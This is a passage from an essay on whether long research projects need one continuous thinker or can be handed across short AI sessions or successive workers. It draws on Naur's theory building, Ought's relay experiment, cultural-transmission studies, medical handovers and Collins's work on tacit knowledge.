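Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' main product is a theory of their program, rather than the program itself. He takes his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with a theory of their program know what each part corresponds to in the outside world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it when needs change. To change it well, they have to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thinks that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can the resemblances between faces or between the tastes of wines.

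His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger version of the language on a different computer, and arranged to get group A's annotated code, full documentation, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

When group B proposed ways to add the new features, group A instantly saw that several of the major proposals didn't use facilities already built into the compiler, and relied on patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A suggested simple solutions that fit the existing structure, and group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made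 it entirely ineffective.

The documentation discussed the overlooked facilities at length, but group B's programmers didn't see that it applied to their work. That fits Naur's view that the important part is recognising what is relevant, and it suggests that more documentation would have helped little. A better reader might still have seen the connection, and AI systems can read and compare far more text than group B could.

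In Naur's example, programmers went on changing the compiler for years after the people who understood it were gone, and its design decayed. Naur explains that there are usually many correct ways to make a change, and only someone who holds the theory can tell which ones fit the program and which are patches. A chain of AI sessions could fail in the same way, with every change passing its tests while the whole project became steadily harder to work on.

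Another of his examples is a system of about 200,000 lines of code that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting when it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites received documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

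Naur calls a program dead when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He says in one place that rebuilding the theory from documents alone is strictly impossible, but elsewhere only that it is costly at best and likely to produce a somewhat different theory. He would usually discard the code and let the new team solve the problem from scratch, which he thinks would cost no more. In the cost model, this is the extreme case, with g close to one.

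But his view doesn't require anyone to stay for the whole life of a program. New programmers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who already have it, much as a music student learns from a teacher. A program can therefore outlive its original team if the generations overlap. Developers could arrange something similar for AI by keeping an earlier session available to review a new instance's plans. The old session would have little room left in its context window, but group A needed very little time to spot a bad proposal.

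### Practice and notes

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reached a similar view from much smaller jobs. By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. He thought the fundamental problem was that they didn't improve with practice as his human editors had (Patel, 2025). When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few suggestions were bad. After he showed it his own version of a paragraph, it could start to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his preferences when the session ended.

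Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having practised. Patel says this would never work, however good the notes became.

His saxophone students are complete beginners, though, while each new worker on a research project arrives with general training. A closer comparison would be a series of trained saxophonists, each given notes on one unfamiliar piece, who might find the notes very useful. Patel's editors are a better example because they could already edit when they started and then learned what suited his podcast.

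He also complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement. That reason was easy to write down, and a comment in the code could have prevented the problem.

In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought other weaknesses usually held AI systems back. At the time, they couldn't match a software engineer given three hours, which he blamed mostly on confusion and poor skills as agents. Progress since then supports his view, because time horizons on software tasks have grown from about two hours to about a working week even though the models still don't learn on the job as people do.

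A commenter on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* gave an example closer to research, from their work on the early design of a strange new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). After a month or two of puzzling over it, they had a large set of interconnected concepts that applied only to that device. If someone then suggested a laser with lower peak power, they could immediately list the good and bad effects and start addressing the bad ones, even if the question had never come up before.

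The commenter thought that language models could never do a month of work such as lidar research without new algorithms. The commenter did expect AI to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, though this would also take a person a month, partly because the work can be split. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but said the fair test was whether an AI could do the month of lidar research itself, not whether it could answer questions that an expert had already spent the month studying.

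Even if the commenter is right about how this understanding forms, it took only a month or two to build. If every replacement had to rebuild it from nothing, each would need up to about 330 hours. By the earlier formula, a chain of people who each stayed for four months could then finish the project with twice the labour of a continuous thinker. The lidar example therefore supports long episodes, but not the need for the same person throughout.

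Another commenter objected that people need more than a year to become surgeons or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. Much of that time goes to general training, which an AI system can have before a project starts. The time needed to learn would be a problem for short episodes only in a field so new that nobody had yet written down what its experts know.

People often say that new employees take at least six months to become useful. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel considered whether a large enough context window could get around his own argument by holding those six months of experience. He rejected the idea because it would take too much memory. By his figures, Meta's Llama 3 70B uses about 35 million times as much memory for each token in its context as its parameters devote to each token of its training data. He also thinks people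 learn a job by condensing experience into a few good intuitions, not by remembering everything that happened.

He still believed that nobody can build up new skills by passing themselves notes. He hoped instead for an AI that works with someone for a week and then, if the work went well, passes what it learned into the model's parameters. One method would be to train the original model to make the same predictions it makes at the end of the session, with the whole week in its context. The next instance would then start with some of the first one's experience as well as its files.

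By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind about AI research, though not about learning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He points to mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of important problems, including a Millennium Prize problem, despite little sign that it can produce powerful new questions. He thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or models smarter.

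Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said that AI systems still lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he argued that AI research has many measures of progress that anyone can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. These are much like the clicks of Simon's safe. If a measurement shows that a change worked, the next worker can build on it without having the feel for the project that led someone to try it.

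Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't game. Patel answered that good general measures already exist, and suggested others, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. Their disagreement also matters outside AI research, since the chemist had no such measure for her ideas about the cause.

### Teams that stay and workers who leave

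Tom, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, suggests that the calendar time a large team needs for a task may be a better guide to its intrinsic difficulty than the time one person needs. The two times have been very similar for METR's tasks, but they could soon diverge rapidly as the tasks get longer.

When a team finishes a project quickly, this shows that people can work on different parts of it side by side, but not that they can replace one another. The programmer who builds the checkout may stay with it for the whole month, ask colleagues about the other parts, and report to a manager who remembers why the team rejected an earlier design. In the scheme with 80-hour agents, all of these people would be gone after two working weeks. The chemist's 6,000 hours might divide well among three people who each stay for a year, but badly among 75 people who each stay for two weeks.

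A mathematician's year of serial work on one conjecture may be impossible to divide among people working at the same time, but a succession of mathematicians might still be able to do it.

The case against splitting also relies on accounts of people who stayed on their projects, which may make it look stronger than it is. Newman had little reason to record his nudges, since he would be there the following week to act on them. Naur's fault-finders already knew their system, so naturally they couldn't think of a document they needed. People who knew they would leave on Friday and couldn't be called afterwards would have written down much more, and patient AI agents might write more still. Some of what these accounts describe as impossible to hand over may be knowledge that nobody had yet needed to record.

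Naur's compiler case is harder to explain this way. Group A had a contract to help group B and gave it the compiler's documents. Group B's programmers were highly motivated to use them, but still overlooked some of the compiler's facilities that the documents discussed at length.

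## Experiments in which people pass on unfinished work

Several groups of researchers have run experiments in which strangers take over unfinished work, using tasks short enough to repeat many times.

### Ten minutes each

The research organisation Ought wanted to know how finely people can divide intellectual work. Its *factored cognition hypothesis* is that people can carry out complex cognitive tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or analysing a dataset, by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained pieces. A piece is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing about the larger task. A person working on one piece of a hard physics problem, for example, would not need to have seen the problem or even know that it is about physics. Taken to its limit, the hypothesis implies that enough people with ten minutes each could do any intellectual work.

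This claim is stronger than the one about chains of episodes, because a worker in a fully factored project sees only one piece of the work, while the chemist's Monday replacement may read everything in the folder.

Ought's interest came from AI safety, where Paul Christiano had proposed building a capable AI system out of many copies of a model trained to imitate a person, with each copy doing a little of the work. Developers can collect many examples of what people do in ten minutes but very few of what they do in ten years, so each copy could work for only a short time. The plan could compete with other ways of building AI only if hard problems could be split into pieces that short.

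From September to November 2018, Ought tested a simpler arrangement, a relay. It recruited 103 volunteer programmers to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both some mathematical insight and a working program. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of this took over. The relay continued in ten-minute episodes, with each player able to see the original problem and everything earlier players had left, until someone computed the right answer, which the website could check.

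The players started 40 problems and worked for 48 hours in total, which makes 288 turns. They solved four.

Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay took 48 hours in total, or 12 hours per solution, which is 8 to 36 times as long. That ratio is crude because it includes time spent on problems the players never finished. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so some stopped before a lone player would have finished. But the average problem got 72 minutes of work, which is near the top of Ought's estimate for a lone player.

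Some chains did well. Players solved the problem Prize Strings in three turns, each quickly building on the last. After 13 attempts at another problem, A Scoop of Blancmange, their answer was within 0.00000001 of the correct one, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

The longest chain had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. The players were writing a program to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program recorded which digits had appeared, but one line didn't mark the first digit as used, so the program would have missed 9876543210, for example. That line was still there when the last player finished. By then the program was large and the problem complicated, and ten minutes was not long enough to understand both and find the fault.

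### What the players needed from the notes

One player said the relay felt like working with oneself across time, as when someone drops a problem and comes back to it later. On some problems, the player could quickly follow what the others had done. On others, the player found a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took the whole ten minutes.

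This player made the most progress when someone had left a next step that could be done without understanding the rest. One of the problems about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a programmer could write that in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. Bugs were harder to hand over, because finding one often required understanding both the problem and the program.

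The players gradually found ways to save each other time. They put labels in square brackets and crossed out dead ends, so newcomers could tell which parts to skip. On one problem, several people gave up their turns to clean up the notes and write out the next steps. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, came to think that anyone who splits off a piece of work should first decide exactly what result it must return. He also wanted software that would let players hide whatever the next person didn't need.

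Clear next steps do not remove the difficulty, because some player still has to understand the problem well enough to see that it needs a fast primality test, and that player also has only ten minutes. The relay had the same planning problem as Cotra's scheme of 80-hour agents, but on a much smaller scale.

Goldhaber and his co-author Owain Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on Project Euler problems than the usual way of working. They wrote "probably" because they had not run a rigorous comparison. Most volunteers worked on only a few problems, and teams might do much better once they had practised dividing problems and coordinating. Goldhaber later added that he couldn't tell whether the poor results came from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software.

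### Workers who last a day

Six months before the relay began, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had argued that Christiano's plan would fail because its workers would be too short-lived. He imagined workers who each last one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and are clever enough to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on how the slope of a function of very many variables changes from point to point. Yudkowsky could think of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough for an engineer to use it without knowing calculus. Even if one existed, he thought, someone who didn't know calculus would be unlikely to come up with it.

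The workers could still produce the method by following instructions they didn't understand, but then the instructions would contain all the intelligence, and someone would have to write them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that one-day workers of slightly below average intelligence would ever invent the wheel, but he thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things.

Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince him was to run the experiment. He thought the two of them disagreed about how far people can break up cognitive work, and hoped to find simple, concrete tasks where they predicted different results. He believed that even people who each have only a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers. But he agreed that splitting up the work could do no better than letting one person think for as long as they liked. He also thought his approach would almost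 certainly fail if it made AI systems even ten times slower than their rivals.

Christiano's standard is much stricter than Greenblatt's cap of 100 times the normal labour. The relay's ratio of 8 to 36 is well within Greenblatt's cap, but most of that range is too high for Christiano's standard.

Much of Yudkowsky's example concerns general education, which researchers and AI models already have when a project starts. His argument still applies to concepts that people develop during a project, like the lidar engineer's, if the hardest one takes longer than an episode to learn and nobody can break it into useful parts. Every new worker would then run out of time before reaching where the last one stopped.

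Something like this happened to the players who spent their whole turn reading ten pages of notes, but the primality test is the kind of piece Christiano hoped for. The relay did not settle their disagreement. One person could understand and solve any of its problems in an hour and a half, so none required an idea that takes a day to learn.

### Players with two lives

Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, got much better results from chains of people who each worked briefly. They organised 80 people into ten chains of eight and had each person play ten simple video games. Players had to carry a key to a door while avoiding monsters in one game and push boxes into holes in another. The instructions explained which keyboard keys to press but not how the games worked.

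Each player had two lives per game, then wrote a message to the next person in the chain. The text box already contained the message the player had received, which they could keep, change or delete. Each player's bonus depended partly on how well the next player did, so they had a reason to write something useful.

The first players beat almost 20 levels over the ten games, and each later generation beat about 1.5 more than the one before. Later generations also needed fewer key presses to finish a level. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who played the same games alone and had as many lives as they wanted. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average lone player and used about as many lives.

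Learning curves differed from game to game but were similar for chains and individuals. The area under each game's curve had a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups, so the games that individuals learned slowly were mostly slow for chains too. The evidence that chains did as well as individuals comes from the highest levels they reached, because the correlation could have been the same if chains had always got half as far.

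The comparison is imperfect because the lone players came from a separate study, which recruited people through a different website and paid them differently. Having unlimited lives may also have made them more willing to experiment. But they restarted from the level where they had died, while every newcomer to a chain had to start from the first level, which if anything put the chains at a disadvantage. Each game also had only four to six levels, so counting levels might have missed a loss as large as the one Liu found in chains of AI players in some games.

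The messages grew from a median of two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. Concrete information about how the game worked or what to do helped the next player. Beyond that, a longer message made no difference, and remarks about the writer's confusion had no clear benefit. Good players edited the text more than weak players, who tended to leave it alone, so a chain could recover from a bad turn. Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that their predecessor had completed, and the next player, reading much the same message, completed it again.

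### Why the games went better than the relay

The game players spent about half as long on each game as people in the relay spent on a turn. A typical session of ten games lasted 47 minutes in the first five generations and 57 minutes in the later ones, so each game took five or six minutes, including reading the old message and writing a new one.

They had much less to read. Six sentences take perhaps half a minute, whereas the relay's documents could take eight to ten minutes. If each player spends eight minutes of a ten-minute turn catching up, it takes five people to do the work of one. In an hour-long turn, the same eight minutes would add only about 15% to the total labour. By this calculation, the relay might have worked tolerably well with longer turns, but Ought did not continue the experiment.

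Each lesson from the games could also be used on its own. A player who reads that they must get the key before going to the door can use this without knowing how the last player found out. Notes on a half-solved mathematics problem are less useful without the reasoning that connects them.

The game players also had the advantage of inheriting advice but no unfinished work. Each newcomer started a fresh game, so earlier mistakes did no harm unless they got into the message, and players could often spot a bad tip within two lives. Relay players inherited a program with all its errors. They also couldn't confirm that they were on the right track, since Project Euler checks only the final answer. Game players who beat a level knew that the advice had worked so far, much as the clicks of Simon's safe confirm partial progress.

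Researchers hand over both kinds of thing. The chemist's replacement would get a list of explanations she had ruled out, a test rig and an analysis script. If one line of the script were wrong, 41 replacements might run it without noticing the mistake.

### A faster wheel that nobody understood

The messages in the games explained how things worked. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether a chain can make progress without any explanation. They asked French university students to speed up a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements.

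Each student had five tries, then passed on only their last two arrangements and the results. There were 14 chains of five students. The average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to about 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their turns, the students took a test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 out of 10, and the fifth students averaged 4.5.

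So the chains achieved most of the possible improvement while nobody in them understood the wheel any better than the first student had. Each student needed to pass on only two arrangements and two numbers. This worked because every try gave a clear score, so students could keep what was faster without knowing why. Patel's argument about AI research relies on much the same kind of clear feedback. Derex and colleagues did not have anyone make all 25 tries alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much progress, if any, was lost in the handoffs.

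In another 14 chains, students could also write the next person a theory of how the wheel worked. Passing on theories made the wheels no faster on average. A wheel's speed depends on how close its weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass is at the start. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, 32 got one that covered a single factor, and 18 got something irrelevant.

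Students who inherited a correct but incomplete theory understood the half it covered better than students with no theory, but understood the other half worse. This is probably because they built only the kind of wheel the theory favoured, so they never saw what else made a difference.

This could easily happen in a research project. Suppose the chemist had left in her tenth month and had written in her notes that her favoured explanation was nearly certain. Her replacement would probably have designed every experiment around it and had even less reason than she did to look at the kinked curves. It might have worked better if she had handed over the measurements without the explanation. A continuous thinker can also become attached to a wrong idea, and has no newcomer to question it.

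Other researchers dispute that the students needed so little understanding. A critic quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* pointed out that the students did not tinker at random, and avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* mentions a later experiment with the same kind of wheel, in which understanding helped improve performance.

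The wheel and the track also stayed the same throughout. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works do well only until conditions change. If the usual material runs out, they can't tell which features of the old design they must keep. Conditions in a research project change all the time, because its results keep altering what is worth trying next.

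### Interruptions

Someone who returns to a task after an interruption also has to reload it, but can use their own memory as well as the page. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) studied whether splitting a task into smaller pieces makes this easier. They had 110 people add up a receipt, sort seven lines of text or transcribe half a minute of speech. Everyone did their task both whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions. In the split version of the receipt task, people saw one price at a time and typed in the new running total.

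Splitting the work generally made it slower. Without interruptions, the arithmetic took about 42 seconds longer when it was split. But people made fewer mistakes on all three tasks, and 77% of them found the pieces easier. One explanation Cheng and colleagues offer is that the extra steps made people write down what they would otherwise have kept in their heads.

In the interrupted conditions, people had to solve a small arithmetic problem before continuing, eight times in all and roughly every ten seconds. The interruptions tended to slow people doing a task whole but hardly affected those doing it in pieces. The statistical evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.10), although interruptions clearly slowed people who were adding up the whole receipt.

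A running total is an ideal handoff note because one number holds everything needed to continue. The researchers chose tasks that divide in an obvious way, and they note that many complex tasks don't. The same person also did all the pieces each time. Still, the experiment supports one of Cotra's suggestions, that writing down the state of a piece of work may be worthwhile even for someone who works alone. It also shows that splitting a task can improve quality while taking more time, and a count of total labour would leave out the gain in quality.

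### Changing doctors

Hospital staff hand over unfinished work at the end of every shift, and mistakes in the handover can kill patients. In 2003, the body that accredits training programmes for American doctors limited shifts for residents (doctors in specialist training) to 24 hours. According to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE) trial*, the rules allowed four more hours to transfer patients safely to the next resident.

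Later rules cut the shift limit for interns, who are in their first year, to 16 hours. Shorter shifts should leave doctors less tired, but they also mean more handoffs. *Shorter hours for interns can increase handoff risk* reports that the minimum number of handoffs between interns rose from three with 30-hour shifts to as many as nine with 16-hour shifts. The interns on shorter shifts had 14 extra hours out of the hospital during each call period but slept for only three of them.

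In 2015 and 2016, the iCOMPARE trial randomly assigned 63 training programmes in internal medicine either to keep the standard limits on shift length or to set shifts as long as they liked. The share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6% the year before to 12.5% during the trial in the flexible programmes, and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers had decided in advance to count flexible shifts as no worse if the difference between these changes was less than one percentage point, and the upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.93 points. They couldn't rule out that flexible shifts were worse for readmission within 30 days or unusually long stays.

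Programmes that could avoid some handoffs between residents did not have fewer deaths, which suggests that handoffs were not doing patients serious harm. But doctors in those programmes may also have been more tired, and the trial can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of fewer handoffs.

Studies of anaesthetists come closer to measuring the effect of a single handover. A Canadian study of 313,066 adults who had major surgery counted how many died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days. The rate was 44% among patients whose anaesthetist handed over to another during the operation, and 29% among those who had the same anaesthetist throughout. University of Michigan IHPI (2018), a health policy institute, reported that after statistical adjustment there was still about one additional bad outcome for every 15 handovers.

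One in 15 is less than 7 percentage points, so other differences between the patients accounted for more than half of the original 15-point gap. For example, long and difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of someone's shift. The adjustment may not have removed all such differences.

*Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality, Readmission, or Postoperative Complications Among Adults* (2022) describes a trial in which researchers in Germany assigned handovers at random. The patients were already quite ill and were having major operations that would last at least two hours. Physician's Weekly reported that 908 of them had a complete handover to another doctor and 909 had none. The 12 hospitals used no common procedure for the handovers. After 30 days, the groups did not differ in deaths, readmissions and serious complications combined, according to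 a summary by Links Medicus (2022).

The German trial is the better guide to what a handover does, although its patients and hospitals differed from the Canadian ones. It is also a reason to be careful with any study that compares projects that changed hands with projects that didn't. People often leave a project because it is going badly or taking too long, so such projects may have been more likely to fail even if those people had stayed.

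It isn't surprising that one anaesthetist can replace another. Monitors show much of what the new doctor needs to know, and examining the patient can reveal more. Both doctors have trained for years in the same methods. The first doctor's knowledge of this particular patient is at most a few hours old, and a short conversation can convey much of it. But a chemist taking over work on a battery that has been failing for three years can't see its history just by looking at the cell.

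### Too short to have much to lose

All of these experiments were short compared with a research project. The longest relay chain took less than seven hours of work. A chain of game players spent about 45 minutes on each game, and students in the wheel experiment had 25 tries between them. The anaesthetists had been looking after their patients for a few hours.

So nobody in these experiments had time to develop the kind of understanding that Newman and Naur describe, and they had almost none of it to lose at a handoff. The success of the game chains is good evidence that people can pass on lessons they know they have learned, but it is hardly evidence about lessons that take a year to form. The relay's failure doesn't support the idea that research needs a continuous thinker either, because longer turns might have solved most of the relay's problems.

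A direct test would give the same long project to several people working alone and to several chains of strangers. With five of each and a 1,000-hour project, the test would take at least 10,000 hours of skilled work, about four times as much as METR collected to time all its tasks. The project would still be only a sixth as long as the chemist's.

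## Field studies of what written records leave out

Real projects give people time to build up understanding that short experiments can't create. Nobody randomly assigns strangers to take over such projects, but similar situations arise when scientists try to repeat published work, when inventors lose a partner to an early death, and when outside programmers repair code that others know well.

A newcomer may struggle because nobody wrote down a detail that someone knew or could have found out. Better notes would solve that problem, so a chain of short episodes could still work. Alternatively, the missing knowledge may be impossible to put into writing, however hard people try. Only this second cause supports the view that research needs one continuous thinker.

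### What Polanyi and Collins mean by tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career looking for it in laboratories. His paper *The TEA Set* (1974) illustrates it with algebra. A teacher can explain in a week how to move a term from one side of an equation to the other. But the pupil must already know that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint pen, and on Tuesday as on Monday, and that a capital X sometimes means something else. There is no end to such rules, and nobody learns them from a list.

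This kind of tacit knowledge doesn't hinder a handoff, because researchers and AI models already have it from their general training.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines tacit knowledge more practically, as knowledge that scientists can pass on in person but have not put, or cannot put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions. A newcomer may therefore have difficulty either because the knowledge cannot be written down or because nobody has written it down. His case studies are useful partly because they contain enough detail to distinguish the two.

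### A laser that nobody could build from the articles

In early 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory got a new kind of gas laser working. The transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser ran at much higher pressure than earlier gas lasers, which gave it more power. The laboratory kept it secret for two years and announced it in 1970. It was inexpensive, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

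Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had made one work from written sources alone, although several had tried. Laboratories succeeded after visits and phone calls to another laboratory that had a working laser, or after someone moved between the two laboratories. Twice, people told him they had failed to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser.

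In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that many of them didn't know the wire from the laser's large, heavy capacitor to its top electrode had to be short. A long wire has too much inductance (it resists rapid changes in current). People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode, but those with only a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench, and their lasers didn't work.

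"Keep this wire short" is easy to write down. The early builders left it out because they didn't know it mattered.

The articles and the advice could also mislead. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another found the shape impossible to machine. A third had complete success with electrodes filed roughly from templates, as did an American laboratory with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

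Rivalry makes this case hard to interpret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that published articles always contained enough to prove that you had done the work but never enough to let others do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Someone writing for their own successor has a reason to share what they know. Collins also admits that he chose a field likely to illustrate his argument, since it was new and involved practical skill.

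The laser also did not depend on the people who first built it. Collins accepts that a laboratory could reinvent it without reading anything, and one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more complicated version. Experts in the right field needed months at most to rebuild the missing knowledge.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A struck crystal rings like a bell, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Vladimir Braginsky's group in Moscow had been reporting Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire for about 20 years, but until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

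In 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, but their highest reading was only 20 million. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece had never been as good as he had said. Here the written record was more reliable than the expert's memory.

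He came back in June 1999. After about 90 hours in the laboratory over one week, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. A Glasgow physicist later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on through visits like these. Some of his examples fit more than one kind.

| Kind of knowledge | Why it isn't in the record | Example from the sapphire work |
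|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Using a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved a pumping time of two and a half hours |
| Mismatched salience | The writer doesn't realise that the reader needs to be told | Hanging the crystal from a very short thread |
| Ostensive | People can show it far better than they can describe it | How much grease to put on the thread |
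| Unrecognised | The holder doesn't know that it matters | Some details of the thread and how to clamp it |
| Uncognised | The holder can do it but can't say how | None of importance (his general example is forming sentences in one's native language) |

A careful writer who knew what the reader lacked could record anything in the first two rows. The Russians had published some of it. Their book mentioned pork fat as a grease and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic. Naur's second group of programmers had the same trouble with the compiler's documentation.

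Knowing how much grease to put on the thread is a better candidate for knowledge that is hard to write down. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. One physicist could judge the amount by looking at the band it left on the crystal. The Russian sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that only some people's skin worked, so they began to record in their notebook whose grease was on each thread. This crude description let them compare results and repeat the good ones.

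The Glasgow group's leader said the most important thing they learned was patience. They used to accept a low reading after several runs gave the same result, but the Russian would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. Collins thinks a paper could convey part of this by stating how many months and attempts a result took at first, and how many it still takes, so that a newcomer would know not to give up after a week.

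So even the parts of the method that were hardest to describe passed from one group to another in about three weeks of shared work. That supports having successive workers overlap, but not keeping the same one throughout. The 20-year delay also makes the method seem harder to pass on than it was, because the early Russian work was connected with missile guidance, the Cold War limited contact, and Western physicists couldn't tell whether the Russians had better techniques or just better crystals. In July 1999 an Australian group reported that it had also reproduced the Russian results, using tungsten wire.

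### Cancer experiments and their missing details

Collins followed two techniques closely. From 2013 to 2020, a much larger team tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer-biology papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the papers described none of the experiments fully enough for the team to plan a repeat without asking the original scientists for more detail.

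About half of the experiments (94) needed few or some clarifications, 60 needed a moderate number, and 39 needed a lot. In one minor case, the paper left out catalogue numbers for materials and the density of cells at one stage. In one of the worst cases, it left out the number of cells injected into each mouse and the days on which the scientists took measurements.

These are all ordinary facts that fit in a line or two, and the original laboratories had often recorded them. One group supplied the ages of its mice, its injection procedure, its raw data and a detailed staining protocol. It also shared a test that it had left out of the paper because the journal limited extra figures. A successor in that laboratory would have had all of this in the folder. The original scientists were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never replied. One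 answered a request for details by saying they had used "a standard procedure".

The next stage is more relevant to whether research needs one continuous thinker. The team wrote full protocols for 87 experiments, and independent experts reviewed them, often with help from the original scientists. Laboratories started 76 of these experiments, and 51 still needed changes once work had begun. The laboratories made all the necessary changes in 21 of the 51.

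In one experiment, the team had to inject mice with tumour cells that glow, wait until the glow reached a set level, and then give a drug. The mice became ill on schedule, but the glow never appeared. The team selected brighter cells, ran a small pilot study to find the right timing, and completed the experiment. Another experiment required at least 80% of the cells to carry a particular gene. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original scientists' suggestions, but stopped without reaching 80%.

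Errington and colleagues consider several explanations for such failures. The protocol may have left out an important step, or the new laboratory may have departed from it without noticing. The result may have depended on something nobody had identified, or the original method may never have worked as reported. Only some of these explanations involve unwritten knowledge held by the original scientists, and the study can't show how often the lack of that knowledge was the cause. The team solved the problems it could by running more experiments, which is a form of reload time.

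The project completed 50 of the 193 experiments, or 26%. That figure is a poor measure of how much knowledge was missing, because the project also ran short of money and materials. The team dropped some workable experiments to pay for others that were further along, and waited more than a year for a legal agreement to transfer one piece of DNA before making its own. Unlike this team, the chemist's replacement on Monday would already have the materials in her freezer, along with her folder.

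Trying to repeat work can also reveal unwritten knowledge. *Replication after Collins*, an observational study of psychologists, describes how replication forces researchers to think about what counts as the same experiment and what role skill and experience play. A long project could use this by having a newcomer try to reproduce an important result from the notes while the person who first got it is still there to see what goes wrong.

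### Records that teams keep for themselves

Scientific papers are written to inform and persuade other scientists. A software team's bug records are closer to a project's written state, since the team keeps them for its own use. In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) compared such records with what had actually happened, using case studies of individual bugs and a survey of software professionals.

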